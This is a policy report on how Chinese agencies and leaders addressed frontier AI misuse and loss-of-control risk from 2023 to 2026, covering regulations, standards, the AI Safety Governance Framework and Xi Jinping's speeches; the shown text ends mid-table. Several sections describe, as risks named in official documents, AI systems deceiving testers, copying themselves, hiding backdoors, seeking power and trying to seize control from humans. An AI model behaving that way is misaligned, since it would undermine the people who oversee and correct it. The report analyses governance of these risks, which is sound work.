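# How the Chinese government has treated loss-of-control and misuse risk from frontier AI, 2023–2026

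## How China makes AI policy, and what "loss of control" means in it

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Governments have begun to plan for two ways these models could do serious harm. People could misuse them, mainly for cyberattacks or for biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. A system could also act outside human direction in a way people cannot readily stop, which specialists call loss of control. In 2023 Chinese officials asked in general terms for AI to be "controllable". By 2026 they were warning that AI might copy itself, seek power or escape its test environment, and they treated this as a risk to prepare for.

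The Chinese state pushed for fast development and wide use of AI throughout 2023–2026, and observers disagree about how much weight to give the warnings about risk alongside that push. Some of the disagreement is about whether developers had to do anything differently after a test or an incident showed that a model was dangerous, and whether anyone held a model back. Answering these factual questions requires knowing which agencies write Chinese AI policy and which of their documents companies must obey. The vocabulary matters too, because translators render the key terms in several ways.

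### Who decides and who drafts

The Chinese Communist Party holds political power and directs the ministries through Party commissions above them and Party committees inside them. The State Council, China's cabinet, issues the major development plans. The agencies one tier below it issue nearly all AI regulations; they need political approval from above but work out the requirements themselves. Matt Sheehan, in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, a 2026 survey of the bureaucracy, cautions that outsiders see little of its internal politics and that parts of his account are informed speculation.

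The most important of these for AI is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates online services and has written and enforced most of the binding rules. It also serves as the office of a Party body, the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, which Xi Jinping once chaired and his chief of staff, Cai Qi, now chairs. This gives the CAC close links to the top leadership. But Sheehan describes it as an organisation built around content and ideology, with a mostly domestic outlook.

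TC260, the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, does much of the technical drafting and works under the CAC. It publishes the AI Safety Governance Framework, a non-binding catalogue of risks and remedies, and has since set up a working group on AI safety, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. Companies also help write the tests that they will have to pass. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek and MiniMax helped draft the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), the national safety standard for generative AI services, alongside universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

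The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, had little to do with AI policy until ChatGPT appeared. The leadership had spent 2020 to 2022 disciplining the country's technology companies, but the gap with the United States now alarmed it, and it apparently asked the NDRC to coordinate AI policy across ministries. No public document describes this role, and Sheehan could not establish how well the coordination works. But the NDRC has been listed second on key regulations since mid-2023, so an agency that mainly promotes economic growth is also involved in regulating AI.

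The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) oversees AI in industry, co-signs the CAC's regulations, and supplies technical work and testing through its institutes. The Ministry of State Security, the foreign intelligence service, takes part in testing related to cyber vulnerabilities. None of these bodies is clearly responsible for judging whether a frontier model is too dangerous. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both China and the United States, where the skill to evaluate a model and the power to act on the result often lie with different people and agencies.

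### Which documents bind a developer

The same phrase about controllable AI has very different consequences for a company in a ministry's regulation than in a speech by Xi. The table lists the instruments from least to most binding.

| Instrument | Who usually issues it | Does it bind a developer? |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | Party and state leaders | No. It tells officials where to direct their effort. |
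| Plan or "opinions" | State Council; the legislature for five-year plans | No. It gives tasks and targets to ministries and provinces. |
| Framework | TC260, under CAC guidance | No. Drafters of standards take it as a starting point. |
| Recommended standard (prefix GB/T) | National standards authorities | Not by itself, though a regulator may judge companies by it. |
| Mandatory standard (prefix GB) | National standards authorities | Yes, on the technical points it covers. |
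| Departmental rule | CAC and ministries | Yes, with penalties. |
| Law | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Yes, wherever it contains an actual duty. |

Non-binding documents can become requirements fairly quickly. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) notes that TC260 published a draft list of the standards needed to carry out its first Framework only four months after the Framework itself. Standards on labelling AI-generated content were in effect before the end of the year.

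Recommended standards have more force than their name suggests. The Standardization Administration of China's 2025 standard for generative AI carries the GB/T prefix, which marks it as recommended. But according to its introduction, it is meant to support the filing, testing and evaluation of AI services, and officials who handle filings use it as a reference, so companies that want their filings accepted have good reason to comply. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, which translated the standard, said it was unclear whether the stricter measures could be enforced in an industry that competes so hard and releases models so quickly.

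A new law does not always create new obligations. The legislature added a clause on AI when it revised the Cybersecurity Law in 2025, but *AI Safety in China* found no new legal requirement in it.

### Anquan, kekong and shikong

*Anquan* (安全) covers both safety, meaning protection from accidents, and security, meaning protection from deliberate harm. CSET's translation of the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) renders one instruction as "Boost security capability levels", which suggests hacking to an English reader. But the passage goes on to discuss opaque models, hallucinations and algorithmic bias, which most English writers would call safety problems. CSET chose "safety" for the 2025 standard for generative AI because the text deals mainly with accidents and unforeseen faults, even though the Chinese original came with an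 English title that used "security". *Anquan* can also have a broader meaning, since one of TC260's *anquan* requirements for AI services is to check that the supply of chips will continue.

The word *kekong* (可控), "controllable", appears often in Chinese AI policy. The State Council's opinions use it in a passage on global cooperation, which has governments "ensuring that the development of AI is safe, reliable, and controllable". The passage does not explain who should control what. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments on a speech Xi gave in July 2026, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies notes that the word may refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology, as well as to human control of a machine. By itself, then, a call for controllable AI is poor evidence that its author is thinking about AI systems escaping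 human control.

*Shikong* (失控), literally "losing control", is sometimes used in a sense closer to the Western debate. But the 2025 version of the Framework also lists a "loss of control" over know-how about missiles and about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, as China Daily reported in English. That entry concerns extremists or terrorists extracting weapons knowledge from a model, which is misuse. The Framework treats AI escaping human control as a separate risk, so counting how often *shikong* appears would mix the two risks.

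The choice of translation can change which risk a Chinese text seems to describe. For example, the invented phrase 防范智能体失控 is an instruction to guard against the *shikong* of AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks with tools. It could be translated as "prevent loss of control of AI agents", which sounds like a warning about machines escaping their makers, or as "prevent agents from malfunctioning", which sounds like a routine safety instruction. Both are defensible, and only the surrounding text can show which is meant, for instance by mentioning self-replication and deception or deleted files and wrong orders. Arcesati thinks *shikong* in Xi's speech probably refers to the risk of AI systems running afoul, and does not think it clear that China's leaders share the worries of the international AI safety community.

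### The starting point: the 2023 rules for generative AI

China's first binding rules for chatbots and similar services were the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). Seven bodies, with the CAC listed first and the NDRC second, issued them as a departmental rule in July 2023, and they took effect on 15 August. Earlier regulations covered recommendation algorithms (2021) and synthetic media such as deepfakes (2022). The Carnegie Endowment (2023) identified information control as a central goal of all three regulations, basing its reading of the Interim Measures on a draft.

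Before a public launch, a provider whose service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. If it finds illegal content after launch, it must stop the output, correct the model through further training and report the matter. If it finds users breaking the law through the service, it must warn them, limit or cut off their access, keep records and report the matter. Most penalties come from existing laws. Where those laws don't cover a violation, officials can issue warnings, criticise the company publicly, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service.

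The Interim Measures apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 2 exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public there. The exemption makes sense for regulating content, since an unreleased chatbot cannot mislead the public, but it leaves a large gap for loss of control. The measures do not cover a model that, before release, deceives its testers or copies itself inside a laboratory.

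In February 2024, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)* (2024) set out what the pre-launch assessment should contain. Under it, a provider builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, puts a sample of at least 1,000 to the model and checks the answers. At least 90 percent of the answers must be free of all 31 risks. The provider may do this itself or hire an outside assessor. The minimum numbers of questions per risk give some idea of the priorities. The totals in the table come from multiplying those minimums by the number of risks they apply to.

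| Group of risks | Risks | Minimum test questions | Minimum filter keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "core socialist values" | 8 | 400 | 1,600 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 450 | 900 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | 100 | none set |
| Violations of individual rights | 7 | 140 | none set |
| Inaccurate or unreliable output in sensitive services | 2 | 40 | none set |
| Self-replication, deception, malware, weapons | 0 | none set | none set |

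The "core socialist values" group covers plainly political content, such as incitement to subvert state power or to separatism, but also terrorism, violence, pornography and anything else the law prohibits. Its 400 questions therefore need not all be about politics, and a careful tester could include one about making a bomb. Even so, the assessment would measure what a model is willing to write rather than what it is able to do.

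A separate test of refusals must cover at least the two groups on socialist values and discrimination. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of 300 questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5 percent of another 300 that it should answer. The bank of questions it should answer must include some on China's political system, history and heroic martyrs, so a developer cannot pass with a model that refuses whenever politics comes up. Providers also may not train on a source if more than 5 percent of its material is "illegal and unhealthy".

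The document mentions dangerous capabilities once, in the general provisions of Chapter 4. There, TC260 asked providers to be cautious about AI that may be able to deceive humans, replicate itself or modify itself, and to pay attention to malware and to biological and chemical weapons. The wording was specific, and early for an official Chinese text. But the assessment that a provider must submit covers only Chapters 5 to 8, so a company could do nothing about self-replication and still correctly report that it met every requirement.

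The Standardization Administration of China's 2025 standard, which succeeded this document, kept the same 31 risks and 90 percent pass rate. It added some technical duties, including regular inspection of models for hidden backdoors. The passage on self-replication is in neither its main text nor its list of risks. The drafters may have thought that the Framework now covered the subject, but the Framework is not binding, whereas the earlier document was tied to the filing process. By Sheehan's account, the CAC and its subordinate bodies did widen their attention over those years to psychological harm, AI-enabled cyberattacks and the practical risks of agents. Political content had been the core reason for the rules, and the tests for it remained the most developed.

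### The growth policy alongside

In its "AI Plus" opinions of August 2025, the State Council set out to put AI into nearly every part of the economy and public life. It gave provinces and ministries targets for spreading smart devices and AI agents, whose penetration rate is to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. The selling point of agents is that they can act without close human direction. The State Council also backed open-source AI at length, asking universities to give course credit for contributions to it.

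The last of the document's fourteen items covers safety. It calls for systems for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response, and for an "inclusive and prudent" approach that treats different grades of risk differently. It sets no target or deadline. The NDRC coordinates the whole initiative.

The 15th five-year plan (2026–2030), which the legislature passed in March 2026, takes the same approach. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) highlights its promise of "extraordinary measures" to make China a leader in AI and other advanced technologies. The plan's most novel phrase on AI is a call to explore pathways towards 通用人工智能. AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) points out that this can mean "artificial general intelligence", with the connotations of the English term, or simply "general AI".

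This plan covers safety in more detail than the previous one, which contained only a brief reference to innovation in AI safety technology. It calls for risk management over the whole life of an AI system, including safety monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and for stronger algorithm filing and security assessment. Its examples of risk are data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches, not runaway systems or weapons. AI Safety in China considers general wording sensible in a document that has to last five years. That is fair, but such wording also leaves the agencies free to decide whether the plan covers frontier risks.

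Sheehan and Singer concluded in October 2025 that Beijing was giving more weight to development than to risk "in both rhetoric and practice". They also thought detailed technical work on risks and countermeasures might be adding substance to safety talk that had been mostly symbolic. The five-year plan is consistent with both points.

### Levels of uptake, and the problem of causes

This report compares cases by how far a "danger finding" entered policy. A danger finding is a test result or an incident that shows a dangerous capability or behaviour in an AI system, whether or not anyone was harmed. The measure is this report's own, and no Chinese document contains it.

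1. **Statement.** A leader or an official document names the danger.
2. **Guidance.** A framework, a recommended standard or an official notice tells developers how to deal with it, without a penalty for ignoring the advice.
3. **Binding duty.** Developers must test, report, restrict or record something, and face a penalty if they do not.
4. **Changed decision.** A developer or an authority delays, limits or stops the training or release of an actual model.

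TC260's passage on self-replication counts as guidance, despite the word "shall", because no assessment depended on it. The Interim Measures' requirement that providers act against users who break the law is binding and covers some misuse, but it applies only after the provider has discovered the offence. Changed decisions are the hardest to observe from outside, because an official handling a filing could ask a company to hold a model back and publish nothing. The absence of reported cases is therefore only weak evidence that there were none.

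A policy that follows a danger finding may have had other causes. The final generative AI standard came out in April 2025 and took effect that November, but CSET had already translated a draft dated May 2024. Going by dates alone, a reader could credit the standard to any alarming test result from those eighteen months. The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, is a clearer example. According to Sheehan, China did not want to be left out of a new international network of AI safety institutes, and foreign contacts had told its officials that it would not even be considered without an institute of its own. He adds that safety-minded Chinese experts also pushed for one, but he does not mention any danger finding.

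The cause of the leadership's sharper tone in 2026 is similarly uncertain. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, also writing for DigiChina, connects it with the progress of Chinese models, because once they neared the frontier, a government that wanted to lead internationally had to engage with the concerns of others. The link between trigger and response is much easier to accept in the case of OpenClaw, an AI agent that spread quickly in early 2026. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* attributes a series of official cybersecurity warnings to it.

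The best evidence that a finding caused a policy would be a citation of the test or incident in the policy or its drafting notes. Shared wording also helps if the words are unusual. The five-year plan's phrases on monitoring, early warning and emergency response closely follow remarks Xi made to the Politburo in April 2025. This shows that the plan adopted Xi's language, but not what prompted his remarks. An official's own explanation is useful too, though officials like to present policies as prompt responses to events. Without any of this evidence, we can say only which came first.

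## What China's leaders have said about AI escaping human control

Chinese ministries study the leadership's speeches for instructions, so a new word can matter even though the speeches are not binding. Between July 2024 and July 2026, the leaders went from talking about "safety" oversight of AI to talking about "loss of control". The public record of this change is incomplete because the Party usually releases only a summary of what Xi Jinping tells the Politburo, its top 24 officials. In one case, the summary lacked the relevant phrase.

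### Safety oversight and the "gray rhino", 2024–2025

At its Third Plenum in July 2024, the Party's Central Committee adopted a decision on reform that called for a system to oversee AI safety. The instruction was addressed to Party and state bodies and did not specify what AI might do. The decision tied AI safety closely to national security, according to *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a newsletter issue from the research group Concordia AI. In December 2024, an essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank with close ties to the security authorities, took the decision to mean that AI safety would be a key area of work for five years. The dangers it covered included weapons misuse, deepfakes and the prospect of China developing AI more slowly than other countries, but did not explicitly include AI escaping human control.

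In February 2025 the government replaced its 2005 national emergency plan with a new one that listed AI safety among the risks to monitor, alongside animal epidemics and financial anomalies. Three days later Xi led a Politburo study session on public safety that grouped AI risks with natural disasters, industrial accidents and unsafe food and drugs, and favoured prevention. Both the plan and the session dealt with the work of government bodies, not of the companies that build models.

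Ding Xuexiang used stronger language abroad. He is executive vice-premier, head of the Party's science and technology commission and one of the seven members of the Politburo Standing Committee. On 21 January 2025 he told the World Economic Forum in Davos that unchecked international competition in AI was a "gray rhino", a highly probable but neglected danger. He said China would not compete recklessly and called for international cooperation centred on the United Nations. He compared safety to the brakes of a car on a highway, without which nobody can accelerate with confidence.

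Concordia AI notes that top officials rarely call a specific risk a gray rhino, and that in finance the label has tended to accompany concrete government action. The comparison with finance is encouraging but imperfect, because Beijing can rein in its own banks but cannot end a race between countries by itself. Ding's remarks also fit China's usual criticism of American export controls. He named the race as the danger and did not describe what an AI system might do at the end of it. Vice-Premier Zhang Guoqing, a Politburo member whom Xi sent to the Paris AI summit that February as his special representative, spoke only in general terms about promoting development while safeguarding security.

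In April 2025 the Politburo held a study session on AI. Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, briefed the members and Xi then spoke, which is the usual format for these sessions. According to the published summary, Xi described AI's risks in general terms and called for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. He used similar language in each of his 2026 speeches discussed below.

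Three months later Zheng gave a public talk at the World AI Conference (WAIC), held every July in Shanghai. He argued that AI was showing an ability to improve itself and that, once in charge of its own training, it could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap* (2025) treats this as a warning about recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system helps build a more capable successor. Foreign safety researchers discuss this process as one of the main routes to loss of control. Zheng had not spoken publicly on such risks before. He had advised the Politburo in April, but what he said is not public, so we don't know whether he shared this view with the leadership.

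Premier Li Qiang, the country's second-ranked official, opened the same conference. He said that the risks of AI were attracting wide attention, that humanity should always control AI, and that countries needed more of a consensus on how to balance development and safety. The official summary adds little to his 2024 WAIC speech. Concordia AI, whose staff attended, reports that Li discussed some of these topics in more depth than the summary suggests, but the government did not publish his full remarks.

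Another Politburo member, Shanghai's Party secretary Chen Jining, met the AI scientist Geoffrey Hinton shortly before the conference. Hinton's public speeches there were largely about frontier risks such as loss of control, so he may well have raised them with Chen in private. Chen's published remarks were about "coordinating development with safety".

### "Technology out of control", January 2026

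On 30 January 2026 the Politburo held a study session on the industries of the future, and the official readout came out the next day. In CSIS's English version, *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2026), Xi asks officials to "guard against related risks" while they encourage these industries, but he does not name any of the risks.

Qiushi, the Party's theory journal, published the full speech four months later, in its 1 June issue (Li Lecheng, 2026, *Accelerating Forward-Looking Layout and Development of Future Industries*). In the full text, *前瞻布局和发展未来产业* ("Planning Ahead for and Developing Future Industries"), Xi (2026) told officials to prepare for "new types of risk" such as technology out of control (技术失控), ethical lapses (伦理失范) and the abuse of data (数据滥用). He again asked for systems of technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

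The first of those phrases contains the word *shikong*, but the speech covers many technologies besides AI. Xi listed the main fields as quantum technology, biomanufacturing, hydrogen and fusion energy, brain-computer interfaces, embodied AI (robots and other machines with AI in them) and sixth-generation mobile networks, so "technology out of control" has to cover all of them. Most of the speech is about how China can win in these fields. Xi called for extraordinary measures to break foreign chokeholds on key technologies, and he wanted regulation that would keep industry both lively and orderly.

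The January readout left out Xi's mention of *shikong*, so the word's absence from the April 2025 summary is weak evidence that he did not use it then. Someone also approved the phrase for publication in June, about six weeks before Xi used *shikong* in front of a foreign audience.

Yu Xiaohui, who briefed the Politburo in January, heads the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry that takes part in AI safety evaluation and standard-setting. At WAIC in 2025, he warned that people could misuse advanced AI in connection with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. His briefing was the Politburo's second in a year from an expert with public concerns about frontier AI, although the January topic was much broader.

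### The "double-edged sword" speech of 8 July

Xi spoke to about 4,300 scientists and officials in Beijing on 8 July 2026, at a joint meeting for the national science awards and the assemblies of the two national academies. The full Chinese text, printed in Hubei Daily (2026), does not contain the word *shikong* ("loss of control"), but the last of his six points dealt with risks from AI and other frontier technologies. He said these technologies were spreading ever faster and that their "double-edged sword" effect was increasingly evident. He asked for ethical standards in AI and the life sciences, better assessment of safety risks, monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and stronger protection for critical sites and facilities.

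In *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026), Trivium China interpreted the passage as a shift in Xi's tone from "might go wrong" to "is going wrong". The phrase "increasingly evident" (日益显现) does describe something already happening. But the double-edged sword metaphor also implies benefits, and Yu had used it a year earlier. Xi gave no example of harm. The English report from Xinhua, the state news agency, *Xi calls for advancing Chinese modernization through sci-tech innovation* (2026), omits the metaphor and includes only the call for ethics, monitoring and emergency response, so foreign readers relying on it could not have seen the shift that Trivium saw.

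### The WAIC speech of 17 July

Nine days later Xi attended WAIC in person for the first time. His audience included foreign heads of state and government and the heads of international organisations, according to the Chinese Consulate General in Chicago's *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony of the 2026 World AI* (2026). Rebecca Arcesati, writing for DigiChina, ranks his speech there among his most significant public interventions on AI.

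Xi (2026) began *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI* with four questions. In the official English text, the first was "How to get along with thinking machines?" He then made four observations, on openness and innovation, on risk, on the diversity of civilisations and on global governance. In much of the rest, he offered help to developing countries, including 5,000 training places and weather-warning systems for 30 countries.

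Xi's observation on risk begins with the idea that AI should be a trusted tool. He asked countries to take seriously both 内生 and 衍生 risks, which the official translators rendered as "inherent and secondary". The first word literally means arising from within, and suggests problems in the technology itself, such as a model that behaves unpredictably. The second means derived, and suggests harm that follows from the use of AI. "Secondary" may suggest to English readers a lesser risk, which the Chinese does not imply. A Reuters report in Singapore's Straits Times, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), uses "intrinsic and derivative", which is closer. Xi gave no example of either.

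He proposed laws and regulations, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to prevent abuse and malicious use and to ensure "that AI is always under human control". He stated both aims in the same sentence and proposed the same measures for each.

The English text of *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (Xi, 2026) reads "We should put in place laws and regulations", which sounds like a legislative programme. The Chinese verb, 推动构建, is milder and closer to "promote the building of". The sentence is also part of a list of things that all countries should do. About China itself, Xi said only that it was continuously improving its laws, policies, norms for applications and ethical principles. He did not announce a bill, a new agency or a deadline. He ended the observation by opposing countries that stretch the idea of national security in AI or put their own security above that of others,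 a familiar Chinese complaint about the United States.

Xi mentions loss of control near the end. In the official English translation, he says that "we must" regulate AI precisely and effectively and "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". In the Chinese, he says that the faster AI develops, the more precisely governments must judge the degree of regulation and the more promptly they must improve their measures against *shikong* (loss of control). The translation still mentions AI's speed but omits the requirement that precautions keep pace with it. That requirement is more demanding than constant refinement, though Xi sets no point at which development would have to wait for the measures.

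The Chinese sentence is also ambiguous about what would escape control. Its subject is the development of AI technology, and *shikong* has no object. The word could refer to an AI system that its operators cannot stop, or to a whole technology that has developed too fast for regulators to control. The earlier line about AI always being under human control somewhat favours the first meaning, because it concerns AI itself and not the pace of research.

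In his first observation, before he mentioned risk, Xi called on countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". This is hard to reconcile with permanent human control, because once a developer has released an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, nobody can recall the copies, and users can remove the safeguards. Xi did not discuss this problem. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing in the same DigiChina collection, sees a strategic motive for his position. She argues that the popularity of Chinese open models gives Beijing a rare chance to make other countries depend on Chinese technology while the United States has no cheap open alternative. In her view, Xi was not ready to give up that chance, whatever the safety concerns.

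### What Xi meant by "loss of control"

Arcesati regards the speech as Xi's first known mention of loss of control specific to AI. She doubts that China's leaders share foreign researchers' worries about alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals their makers intend. In Western debates, this is often a concern about superintelligent systems that could end human civilisation. The speech does not establish that China's leaders share that concern, because Xi did not mention deception, self-replication, resistance to shutdown or superintelligence. TC260 had written about the first two in early 2024.

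This silence is only weak evidence that China's leaders are unconcerned about losing control of AI, because speeches at this level are general on almost every subject. Xi did not mention cyberattacks or biological weapons either, and no one takes that to mean the leadership does not worry about hacking. Arcesati herself suggests that the word "inherent" could indicate a growing worry that AI systems might behave unpredictably because of design flaws.

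Her other evidence is an essay in the Party's top theory journal, Qiushi, published just before the speech. She does not give its title, but her description matches *让技术永远成为人的工具* ("Let Technology Forever Remain a Tool of Humans") in the mid-July issue (Wen, 2026). Wen Ping, a pen name for commentary, worries that people will give up independent judgement and submit to the output of algorithms. Wen sees a deeper danger that AI will decide who gets information, resources and opportunities while the public can neither understand nor question how it works, turning people into "data nodes". Wen proposes laws, ethics reviews from research through to deployment, and accountability for companies.

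In this account, humans can lose control even when the software works as designed, because people gradually hand over their decisions to it. Foreign researchers also worry about this, but it differs greatly from a model copying itself to another server, and Wen does not mention that kind of escape.

Wen's essay is good evidence of how Party writers think about human control, but weaker evidence of what Xi meant at WAIC. Wen wrote before that speech, quoted the one of 8 July instead, and did not use the word *shikong*. An interview published after WAIC in the overseas edition of the People's Daily (2026) is slightly more helpful. In it, the academic Zhu Konglin explained Xi's question about thinking machines. He began with a technical worry, that humans cannot fully predict the output of some AI systems. He then moved to fears of being replaced by AI, unclear responsibility between people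 and machines, and the need for a stable social order. He concluded that AI must always serve people and never dominate them. Both pieces suggest that, in official usage, malfunctioning machines are only one part of the problem of control.

Writing for DigiChina, Xiaomeng Lu accepts that the meaning may be broad but sees a real change in priority. She says leaders used to mention safety at the end of their remarks or perfunctorily in a list of governance topics. She calls the placement of the "inherent and secondary" risks at WAIC, together with the 8 July speech, a "subtle but meaningful posture shift". The order of topics in Xi's 2026 speeches offers a rough check on her view.

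| Speech | Where the risk passage comes | Words for the danger | Only about AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politburo, 30 January | Inside the last of five points | Technology out of control, ethical lapses, data abuse | No, future industries in general |
| Science conference, 8 July | The last of six points | "Double-edged sword" effect | No, AI and other frontier technologies |
| WAIC, 17 July | The second of four observations | "Inherent and secondary" risks, abuse, loss of control | Yes |

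The table supports Lu's view of WAIC. On 8 July the passage still came last, although ethics and safety had a whole point to themselves. The occasions also differed, since WAIC 2026 was also a meeting on global AI governance, where risk was bound to rank higher than in a speech on science funding. A fairer comparison is with Li Qiang's appearance at WAIC a year earlier, when he had already said that humans must always control AI. The new elements in 2026 were the explicit mention of loss of control and the speaker's rank. This is a modest change of the kind Lu describes, and Ding's warning at Davos suggests that it had been under way for some time.

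Lu's explanation for the shift, that Chinese models have progressed, is harder to test. She thinks that while those models lagged, officials relied on regulating applications and treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant concern. She cites the 2025 Call for AI Red Lines, in which more than 200 prominent AI researchers and former heads of state asked the UN for binding limits on AI development, as an example of the foreign worries that Beijing now has reason to engage with. The diplomatic setting of the WAIC speech and its many offers to other countries fit her account, but they would fit equally well if Xi had become worried and chosen a diplomatic occasion to say so. Lu leaves open whether the shift is strategic or opportunistic, and whether action will follow.

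Schaefer is more concerned with the consequences of Xi's remarks than with what he believes. She expects more testing of models' capabilities before release and stricter rules on what Chinese companies may release. Xi mentioned neither. The monitoring, early warning and emergency response he did mention mainly help with systems already in use, and his line about judging the degree of regulation precisely could justify lighter rules as easily as heavier ones. Her forecast depends on how the bureaucracy usually responds to such speeches. A leader's endorsement gives agencies a reason to act, and the Cyberspace Administration of China already had a filing process to which it could add tests. Her prediction is therefore reasonable, but only later rules can confirm it.

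The text suggests that by July 2026 Xi was publicly treating AI that escapes human control as something governments should prepare for, and was no longer only calling for AI to be "controllable". It remains unclear whether he has in mind unreliable agents, a society that defers to algorithms or a threat to human survival, and he may never have needed to choose between them.

### How far the statements went by themselves

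All of these remarks count as statements, the first of this report's four levels of uptake. The Third Plenum decision and the emergency plan went slightly further by assigning work to state bodies, but neither placed a duty on developers. No speech up to the end of July 2026 required companies to run a test, report an incident or hold back a model. None of the published speeches or summaries cites a test result or an incident, so nothing in them links the leaders' change of tone to a particular finding of danger.

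Other officials were more specific in the following weeks. The Straits Times reports that the state security minister named American cyber-capable models as a danger to China's infrastructure. It also reports that Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry's senior official for AI, told a UN meeting in August that China was accelerating research into broader AI legislation. His statement left open whether that legislation would cover loss of control.

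## The AI Safety Governance Framework of 2024 and its 2025 revision

TC260 published the AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and revised it a year later. The 2024 version described AI that copies itself and tries to take control from people, nearly two years before Xi spoke of *shikong* at WAIC. It already listed most of the dangers in the 2025 revision, although some commentators have presented that revision as the moment when extreme risks entered Chinese policy. The main additions in 2025 were a principle about keeping AI under control and some ways to stop a system in an emergency. A third version followed in September 2026, as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported.

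### Who wrote the two versions

The CAC launched both versions at its annual National Cybersecurity Awareness Week. TC260 collected input from companies and researchers for version 1.0, according to the Geopolitechs newsletter post *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. TC260 presented the text as a way to carry out the Global AI Governance Initiative, a set of proposals Xi made in October 2023.

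A different body, CNCERT/CC, led the work on version 2.0. CNCERT/CC is the national computer emergency response centre and also works under the CAC. It brought together AI institutions, research institutes and companies, and TC260 issued the result as one of its technical documents. According to Sheehan and Singer, the acknowledgments list Alibaba and Huawei alongside universities, research laboratories and the technical organisations that advise the government. As with the national standard for generative AI, some of the companies that would have to manage the risks helped to describe them.

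The state newspaper Science and Technology Daily credited "the Chinese government" with drafting the Framework (Lin (2025), in *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*). This is fair shorthand, since the CAC guided the project, but it could mislead readers about the document's legal force. Mark (2024), in *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework*, a note for the law firm Haynes Boone, called version 1.0 "non-binding yet helpful guidance". A developer who ignores the Framework faces no penalty for that alone, although some of its advice repeats duties found in other rules, such as those on personal data.

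Both versions promote AI development as well as safety. The opening principles of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) include "Prioritize the innovative development of AI", and the next line makes preventing safety risks "the starting point and ultimate goal". TC260 did not say what should happen when the two conflict. China Daily reported that, when version 2.0 came out, a CNCERT/CC official said it balanced technological innovation with governance.

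### How the Framework is organised

In version 1.0, TC260 sorted 26 risks into two groups. "Inherent" risks come from the technology, such as opaque reasoning, biased or false output, poisoned training data and hidden backdoors. This group also includes the supply of chips, where TC260 complained about countries that restrict exports. "Application" risks come from how people use AI and include leaked secrets, cyberattacks, weapons, propaganda, discrimination and, listed last, AI that becomes uncontrollable.

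The document then sets out technical measures, followed by ten broader policies for government and industry, such as labelling AI output or training more safety specialists. It ends with advice for developers, service providers, users in sensitive sectors and the general public.

A closing table links the risks to technical measures and wider policies. For false output, which TC260 classed as an inherent risk, the table lists two technical measures: making systems easier to explain and following secure development standards. It also lists wider policies on explainability research and responsible development. Readers can trace the other 25 risks in the same way and see which ones TC260 named without proposing a remedy.

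*TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, describes three structural changes in the 2025 revision. The drafters added a third group of risks, called "derivative", which covers the wider effects of AI on jobs, energy use, education and ethics. They also introduced five grades of risk and arranged the safety advice by stage of a system's life instead of by reader. SESEC thinks the new order leaves fewer gaps. It makes research and development a separate stage, which matters for dangers that could appear before release, but the old order showed each reader which instructions applied to them.

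In his WAIC speech of July 2026, Xi asked countries to take seriously 内生 and 衍生 risks, the Framework's terms for "inherent" and "derivative" risks. Rebecca Arcesati suggested that the first term could point to a growing worry about AI behaving unpredictably. TC260's usage partly supports this, because its list of inherent risks begins with models whose output nobody can predict or trace. But that entry dates from 2024, so the worry was not new, and TC260 did not class AI seizing control as an inherent risk. Geopolitechs treats AI that becomes self-aware and escapes control as an extreme case of derivative risk, though it mistakenly says that version 1.0 also had a derivative category. If Xi's speechwriters took their terms from the Framework, neither term by itself shows that he had runaway systems in mind.

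### AI escaping human control

The table sets the passages on loss of control side by side.

| | Version 1.0 (2024) | Version 2.0 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| What might happen | AI "autonomously acquiring external resources, conducting self-replication", becoming self-aware, seeking power and "attempting to seize control from humans" | The same, with a sudden leap in intelligence added |
| General principle | None on human control | "Trusted application, preventing loss of control" |
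| Human control | Users in key sectors should keep AI "subject to human control" | A control system should "ensure that humans retain the final decision-making authority" |
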